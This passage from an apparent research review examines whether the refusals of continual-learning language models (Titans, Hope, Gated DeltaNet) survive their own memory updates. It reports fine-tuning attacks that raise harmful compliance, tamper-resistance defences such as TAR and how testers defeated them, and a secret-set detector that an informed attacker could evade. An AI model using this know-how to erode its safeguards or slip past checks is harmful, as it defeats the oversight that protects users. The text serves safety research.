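| Model | No update | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 0 | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 26 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 38 | 16 | 4 | 14 |
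| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 4.0 | 12.9 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 5.7 |

Antonelli and colleagues report that adaptation raised the average from 4% to 17%. They got the 17% by using the number of steps that gave the worst result for each model. No single number of steps produced an average that high, and with only 50 requests, each one accounts for two percentage points. The increase still seems real, because the same calculation on a second benchmark of 100 requests gives a rise from about 5% to 23%.

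The effect also varied between models. It was large in Llama 3 8B and the Qwen2.5 models but small or absent in the two largest. The researchers had adapted the settings for those two from smaller models rather than tuning them separately, so better settings might have had more effect. They also ran the test through a commercial fine-tuning service, where neither Qwen3 8B nor a model with 120 billion parameters gave any harmful answers after five or ten training steps on the request alone.

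A language model judged whether the answers were safe. When Antonelli and colleagues tested it on 50 broken outputs that contained nothing harmful, it classified all 50 as unsafe, so they added a validity check and counted broken answers as safe. Counting them this way may partly explain why the rates tend to fall with more steps, since a model that has overfitted to the request may produce only broken answers.

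Learning to predict a request can weaken a refusal because the gradient steps reduce prediction error, and nothing in that loss preserves the refusal. The steps also seem to make some models more compliant in general. After two steps, Llama 3 8B refused 10% of harmless requests on sensitive-sounding topics, down from 30%. This is an improvement for harmless requests, but it also makes harmful answers more likely.

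In other conditions, an attacker chose the material for the gradient steps. The rate of harmful compliance within ten attempts averaged more than 90%, and even the largest models were vulnerable. When the researchers put one such set of material in the prompt without changing the weights, the rate averaged 11%. So although attention and fast weights can carry out the same computation, changing an ordinary model's weights can raise harmful compliance far more than showing it the same text.

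None of these models had a meta-learned update rule. The researchers adapted them by ordinary fine-tuning after safety training had finished. No outer loop had trained the weights for this fine-tuning, and no safety gradient had passed through it. The result is fairly good evidence about a model whose developer switches off inner updates during post-training or uses examples too short to trigger them. It is much weaker evidence about Titans, whose writes can be part of every post-training example and change only a memory module.

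Antonelli and colleagues also propose a way to detect harmful adaptation. The provider keeps a secret set of harmful answers and checks whether an update has made the model better at predicting them. On four of the models, this check caught every attack in the held-out tests and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless updates. They expect that an attacker who knew or guessed the secret set could evade the check, and they call for alignment methods that account for updates during use.

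### Scoring safety after the updates

The direct remedy is to include safety in the outer loss and measure it after the inner loop has run:

L = L_task(W′) + λ L_safe(W′)

Here W′ stands for the fast weights after the inner updates, and λ is the weight on the safety term. In each training example, the model reads a stream and updates its memory. It then answers harmful and harmless requests, and L_safe measures how well it distinguishes them. The harmless requests are needed because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect safety score. The gradients of both terms pass back through the memory writes to the keys, values, gates and W₀. The safety term resembles the one that penalized forgetting in Irie and colleagues' experiments, but it applies to refusals instead of earlier tasks.

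Suppose a stream keeps writing v = 0 to a single weight that needs to stay at 1 for the model to refuse reliably. Let L_task be W′² and L_safe be (W′ − 1)². The total loss, L_task + λL_safe, is lowest at W′ = λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.9 for λ = 9. Raising λ moves this minimum closer to 1, but no finite λ makes it equal 1. In a large network, the conflict may be milder because the model can store the content of the stream and the basis for its refusals in different places.

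Now suppose that the outer loop scores W′ after one write, with λ = 9. The best result is then W′ = 0.9, and several rules achieve it. One starts at W₀ = 1 and writes with η = 0.1. Another starts at W₀ = 1.8 and writes with η = 0.5. Pope's network similarly started above its target, and training brought it down. After ten writes, W is 0.35 under the first rule and about 0.002 under the second. Both rules have the same outer loss, so training on the score after one write does not favor the rule whose W lasts longer.

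Developers would therefore need to score safety at many points along each stream, using streams about as long as those in deployment, which takes a lot of compute. Capping the distance between W and W₀ could limit drift on streams longer than those developers can train on.

### Training models to withstand fine-tuning

The closest tests of this idea come from research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, used an outer loop to make a model hard to adapt to one chosen task. The inner loop simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for K steps on the task to block. If θ is the released model and θₖ the model after k of those steps, the outer loop minimizes

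L_task(θ) − (1/K) Σ L_harm(θₖ)

The first term keeps the model good at a permitted task. The second rewards high error on the blocked task after each step of the simulated attack.

Henderson and colleagues trained BERT-tiny, a very small language model, on professional biographies. They wanted it to recognize a person's profession but not to learn to identify the person's gender, and they replaced all pronouns with neutral ones so that gender was not obvious. After 50,000 rounds of meta-training, the model learned to identify gender no better than a network with random starting weights, even though the test attackers could try 50 combinations of settings. An earlier method that removes information about gender without simulating fine-tuning had no noticeable effect on what attackers could later learn.

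Simulating 16 steps was enough to protect the model against attackers who took up to 1,000. That is encouraging for anyone who can train only on short streams, but the result comes from one pair of tasks and a tiny model. The method also requires data for the harmful task, so it can block only harms that the developer has thought of.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama 3 8B. Their method, TAR, starts from a model that already has a safeguard. In each of up to 750 rounds, it simulates attacks of 64 fine-tuning steps and changes the original weights so that the safeguard survives. Its outer loss has the form

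L_retain(θ) + λ L_safe(θ′)

where θ′ is the model after a simulated attack and L_retain measures the loss of ordinary abilities.

The results depended heavily on the choice of L_safe. When it rewarded a high prediction error for the attacker, the model learned to raise that error sharply in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results when L_safe rewarded uncertainty in the model's predictions about the forbidden material. Training with this reward eventually impeded the simulated attacker at every step.

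The main tests measured whether the model could withhold dangerous knowledge, using multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. In biosecurity, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before attacks and 35.2% on average after 26 kinds of attack, whereas models with four other safeguards scored between 61% and 66% after the attacks. But TAR lowered accuracy on general knowledge questions by about 11 percentage points across the three domains tested.

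Refusals, which are closer to ordinary safety training, improved much less. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded against TAR, compared with 72.5% against the standard model. TAR's score for conversation quality fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Why the protection proved weaker

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR's main result in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. For each attack, at least one run restored accuracy to more than 60%. Fine-tuning on harmless biology text also brought back most of the knowledge that TAR had supposedly removed, which suggests that it had never left the model.

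TAR's protection was traced to the start of fine-tuning, when the first gradients were so large that they apparently damaged the model. An attacker who began with smaller updates could consistently recover the protected knowledge. If the large gradients did cause the damage, TAR worked partly by disrupting the learning process.

A continual learner could not use that kind of protection, because its own harmless updates would also damage it. TAR could use it because its loss, like that of the self-destructing models, measures ordinary performance at θ, before any fine-tuning, and so does not penalize the failure of later learning. The combined loss measures L_task at W′, so it would penalize an outer loop that made the memory's updates destructive, because predictions would get worse.

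The broader record is also discouraging. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials for each combination of model and attack. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defenses, including TAR. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 (on a scale from 0 to 1) while preserving at least 90% of the model's performance on a test of general ability. They also cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

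Safety training is in one way easier for a hosted fast-weight model than for one that people can download. Anyone who downloads a model can choose how to fine-tune it, and much of TAR's weakness appeared when testers changed those choices. A user of a hosted Titans model controls only the text. The inner loss, gates and optimizer stay the same, so the outer loop can train against the exact rule that will run. This is less true of Hope, whose rule changes with the text. The outer loop can also change the rule itself. TAR treats each attack as a fixed shift in the weights and does not compute how training would change that shift. This shortcut is reasonable when the attacker controls the update, but it would be useless for training a gate.

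The company's problem is also harder because its model has to keep learning while staying safe. TAR simulated 64 steps, but a 100,000-token document can cause 100,000 writes to a Titans memory. And if the company publishes the weights, attackers can ignore the learned rule and fine-tune the model however they like.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have given a Titans-like or Hope-like model safety training and then tested its refusals over long streams. Nor does anyone appear to have trained such a model with the combined loss. The experiment is feasible at a modest scale. Researchers could pretrain one Titans-like model and post-train four copies on the same safety examples:

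- a copy whose memory writes are off during post-training
- a copy with the writes on but with W₀ and the projections for keys, values and gates frozen
- a copy with the writes on and all slow weights trainable, using only short examples
- a copy trained with the combined loss, which scores safety at several points in streams of up to 8,000 tokens

Each copy would then read harmless novels, computer code or business correspondence. After 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, the researchers would test it on new harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound similar. They would need more than 50 requests, because if the true rate of harmful answers is 4%, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points with 50 requests and 0.9 with 500.

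Long texts might also weaken refusals through attention rather than through the memory. To separate the two effects, the researchers could transfer W from a copy of the model that has read 100,000 tokens to a fresh copy that sees only the request. Any fall in refusals would then have to come from W. They could also reset W to W₀ in the copy that read the whole text and see whether its refusals return. Released models with Gated DeltaNet layers would allow an easier version of this test if they have had safety training, although outsiders could not compare different kinds of post-training.

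If the third copy kept refusing after long streams and the second did not, the path of the gradient through the update rule would matter, and developers should avoid freezing those parts. If the third copy kept refusing after 1,000 tokens but failed after 100,000, the length of the examples would be the more likely problem. The fourth copy would show whether scoring safety after updates helps on streams longer than those used in training. The researchers would also have to check that this copy still learns from the text, since a memory that had stopped updating would pass every safety test.

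Hope would need a longer version of the experiment, because some of its blocks may keep their changes between sessions. Researchers could give it weeks of ordinary work and test its refusals every day. If the refusals weakened, the researchers could first reset only the fast memories. If that did not work, they could restore the slower blocks one at a time to find which had stored the change.

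## Reading the objective off a learned rule

Testing refusals after long streams can catch a bad update, but only after it has affected an answer. Inspecting the update rule might show earlier what it tends to store. The first step of this inspection is easy when the rule has an explicit inner loop, because the change in W at each token contains the target.

### Recovering the target from a logged update

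For the loss ½‖Wk − v‖², one gradient step changes W by

ΔW = η (v − Wk) kᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k and rearranging gives

v = Wk + ΔW k / (η‖k‖²)

Suppose a log shows W = 0.5, k = 2, η = 0.1 and ΔW = 0.4. Before the update, the memory returned Wk = 1. The target exceeded this output by 0.4 × 2 / (0.1 × 4) = 2, so the target was 3.

An engineer who can run the model can usually record v directly, so the formula is more useful for checking that the code does what its designers describe. It gives the correct target only if it is derived from the loss the layer uses. If the layer used the dot product, the same log would give a target of 2, or −2 if the inner loop performed gradient ascent, as in the models that Liu and colleagues retrained.

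The log also has to include the forgetting rate α, because Gated DeltaNet fades its memory before computing the error, as *Linear Attention Architectures* explains. With α = 0.1 and a true target of 3, W would go from 0.5 to 0.87, and the formula above would give a target of 2.85.

Released code can differ further from the textbook rule. Hu found that the test-time training layers of Sun and colleagues use v − k as the target and normalize the memory's prediction before comparing it with that target. Because of the normalization, an update carries almost no information about two directions of the target, so an engineer could recover only 62 of its 64 dimensions from a log. These layers also compute their gradients in batches of 16 tokens. If the log records W only once per batch, the engineer has to separate 16 writes, which is possible only if their keys are different enough.

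Even a perfectly recovered v is a list of numbers, and knowing that it is the target isn't enough to know what it represents. v is also not unique. As with reversed signs, a linear memory that starts at zero behaves the same if training doubles every value and halves the weights applied to the memory's output.

In some designs, it is clearer where the target comes from. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, it comes from the model's internal state after reading the next token. Feng and colleagues note that the more common reconstruction target is not guaranteed to be relevant to predicting the next token. But the internal state passes through a learned projection, so the resulting target still needs interpreting.

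### Following a write to the output

One way to interpret a write is to measure its effect on later predictions. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) did this for Gated DeltaNet layers in a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of patterns and describes each internal state as a sum of a few of them. Each pattern has the same form as a write, with one content vector stored at one address. Some patterns were active in recognizable places, such as beside the numbers in a list or on pieces of a newly introduced name.

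Young then replaced the model's own writes, one at a time, with the most active pattern from the dictionary. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, this changed the model's predictions less than deleting the write did. Doing better than deletion is a weak test, however. Judging by the medians, the change was about 60% smaller than with deletion in one layer, but less than a third smaller in the other two.

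Young also derived an estimate of how a small write changes the score of a possible next token later in the text:

change in score ≈ (share of the write that survives forgetting) × (a · q) × (u · e)

Here a is the address of the write, u is its content, q is the later query, and e is the vector with which the model scores the token. Suppose α is 0.01 at each of the 100 tokens between the write and the query, a · q is 0.5, and u · e is 2. About 37% of the write remains, so the score rises by 0.37, which multiplies the token's odds by about 1.4.

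For eight selected patterns, this estimate typically explained 98% of the variation in the measured effects. In a broader test of 2,000 single writes, it predicted the direction correctly 84.6% of the time but barely predicted the size. It could still be used to steer the model in some cases. Young chose words that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th as the next token, and wrote the recommended content at three consecutive positions with three times the usual strength. The words then appeared in every continuation, up from a third before.

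The method has not scaled well so far. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the patterns beat deletion only 48% of the time, although the autoencoder reconstructed the memory more accurately than in the smaller model. Dictionaries trained from different random seeds also shared only about 1% of their patterns, so researchers can't reuse one dictionary's labels in another. To infer an objective, they would have to interpret a great many writes and work out what they have in common.

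*DeltaTrace* (2026) traces a later output back through the updates of a Gated DeltaNet memory to the earlier tokens, values and gates that contributed to it. If a model follows an instruction in one run but not in another, comparing the traces might show whether the write gate kept the instruction out of memory or a forgetting gate erased it later.

### How researchers took learned optimizers apart

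A rule determines not only what is written to the weights but also how strongly they respond to an error and how that response changes with experience. The most thorough analysis of this response concerns learned optimizers like VeLO. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, 2020) studied small recurrent networks that take in the gradient for a single weight and output the change to that weight.

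An outer loop had trained each optimizer to keep the average loss low on one of four tasks: linear regression, finding the lowest point of a curved valley, separating two groups of points, or classifying handwritten digits. By that measure, the learned optimizers beat Adam and two other standard methods on every task, even though each standard method used the best of 2,500 settings tried.

The researchers froze an optimizer's internal state, fed in gradients of different sizes and plotted the resulting weight changes. Plain gradient descent produces a straight line whose slope reflects the step size. Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens the line at both ends. Momentum shifts the line up or down, and an adaptive step size changes its slope.

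To see how the internal state itself changed, they looked for fixed points, which are states that stay the same while the gradient is constant. Near a fixed point, even a complicated network behaves almost linearly, and its state separates into components that each follow

s ← βs + cg (plus a constant)

where g is the gradient, and β and c are numbers that the researchers calculated from the trained network. This is the standard momentum rule. If β is 0.9, for example, a gradient loses half its influence in about seven steps.

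Maheswaranathan and colleagues found momentum in the optimizers for all four tasks. In one optimizer for linear regression, a single component matched the best momentum settings, and running that component alone reproduced the optimizer's behavior almost exactly. Clipping was strong in the valley task, where gradients can be very large, and nearly absent in linear regression. On regression and digits, the step size rose and then fell even when the gradient was held at zero, so those optimizers had learned a schedule. The optimizers also took smaller steps after a run of large gradients. Adam has a similar effect through a different mechanism.

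Some of the behavior remained unexplained. In the optimizers for digits, very large gradients produced smaller changes than moderately large ones. The researchers found this with several random seeds but could not say what purpose it served, if any. The digit optimizer also used different step sizes for different layers, and the researchers described their explanation for this as correlational. They could not fully explain how the mechanisms worked together.

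This is encouraging, but the conditions were favorable. Each optimizer took one number as input and produced one as output, and the researchers already knew which loss the gradients came from. They explained how a rule reduces a known loss. With a fast-weight layer, the harder problem is to work out what the learned target means. Similar plots could still be useful there. In Gated DeltaNet, for example, researchers could plot write size against error and compare the slope for genuine corrections with the slope for repeated mistakes.

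### Testing the rule from outside

Researchers can also test a model without interpreting any vectors, by changing one condition and recording how it responds. One such test varies the number of inner steps, but a number the model wasn't trained with can hurt performance for unrelated reasons. A better test would reach the same inner solution by different methods, such as a few steps of MesaNet's usual solver and several hundred steps of plain gradient descent. If the model's answers depended only on how well the layer had solved its inner problem, the literal view would gain support. If a more accurate inner solution improved only recall, the memory view would gain support. If the answers depended mainly on which solver had run, the inner loss would be a poor guide to what the layer does.

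Researchers could also freeze each gate at its average value over many texts. If the model did nearly as well, the layer would look like a simple memory that fades at a steady rate. If it did much worse, the learned weighting of errors would matter a great deal, as the literal view holds. As with Titans, the fairest comparison is to a model trained with constant gates.

Swapping gates can locate the cause of a specific failure. If a model forgets "never name the client" but remembers "use British spelling", researchers could run the text again and give the first instruction the write rates recorded for the second. If the model then remembered both, the write gate was responsible. A large change in behavior after a tiny change in a gate would support the third view, that hard-to-predict updates matter more than the label.

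Replaying a stream in a different order tests whether the rule treats old and new information as its equations predict. Hu worked out a simple case in which a delta-rule memory stores an old value r times at one address and then an unrelated new value r times. Starting from zero, the memory ends up returning

(1 − q)(q v_old + v_new), where q = (1 − η)ʳ

With η = 0.02 and ten writes of each value, q is 0.82, so the old value is still almost as strong as the new one. With 100 writes of each, q is 0.13. An additive memory or a least-squares layer without forgetting would weight the two values equally in both cases.

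The new value must also have nearly the same key as the old one. In Hu's simulations with η = 1 and one write of each value, the memory's output resembled the new value more than the old by a margin of 1.00 when the keys were identical. The margin fell to 0.74 when the keys were moderately noisy and to 0.13 when they were mostly noise. Hu did not test trained language models on contradictory facts and recommends a benchmark that does.

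If a trained model favored recent statements about as much as its logged write rates predict, it would be behaving like an engineered memory. The literal view would gain support if the order of statements made no difference in a layer designed to solve for its whole history at once. The third view would gain support if early documents changed how strongly the model learned from later ones in ways the logs did not explain. In that case, testers could not infer the model's final state from a list of what it had read.

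A further test compares what the memory keeps from familiar and unfamiliar streams. It can use the method from *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025), which trained networks to reconstruct the input text from the internal state of Mamba, a recurrent language model. The reconstructions lost substantially more information about mathematical tokens, names of organizations and non-standard dialects of English than about other text.

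Applied to fast weights, the method could show whether they merely store unfamiliar text less accurately, as expected of a memory outside its training range. A more systematic pattern, such as always letting later dates overwrite earlier ones, would support the literal view. Large and erratic changes to W on unfamiliar text would support the third view. The reconstruction network would need training on both familiar and unfamiliar text, or it would do worse on the unfamiliar text regardless of what W contained. Finding information in W wouldn't prove that the model uses it, and the same limit applies to the probes von Oswald and colleagues trained.

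### Rules that change during the study

For three of their four tasks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues could rely on the optimizer's state settling at a single fixed point. A memory that keeps reading new text need not settle. In Hope, the write rates and targets also depend on what the model has already read, so an analysis made after it has read one novel may not describe the rule after it has read a year of email. Test inputs also cause writes to the memory, so researchers should test copies of the model and then discard them. Each copy shows the rule after only one reading history, and even ten documents can be read in more than 3.6 million orders.

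The tools can also go out of date. If the slower blocks of a continual learner change after release, the same write may have a different effect on the output. Researchers would then have to train a new dictionary of patterns, and the differences Young found between random seeds would make it hard to compare the new dictionary with the old one.

A rule may also fail only on streams longer than any it was tested on. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) found that some parts of Mamba-2's memory kept more than 99.7% of the first token's original strength after 8,000 tokens. The model had not learned to forget, yet it predicted text reasonably well, because 8,000 tokens were usually too few to overload its memory. On texts longer than those in training, the numbers in its memory grew explosively.

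In that case, an engineer could have suspected a problem before running a longer test by extrapolating from the logged gates, but not from the predictions. At the same rate of forgetting, those parts of the memory would still hold about 69% of the first token's strength after a million tokens. Such extrapolation is much harder for a rule that rewrites its own gates, because the rates measured over the first 8,000 tokens may not apply to the next 8,000.
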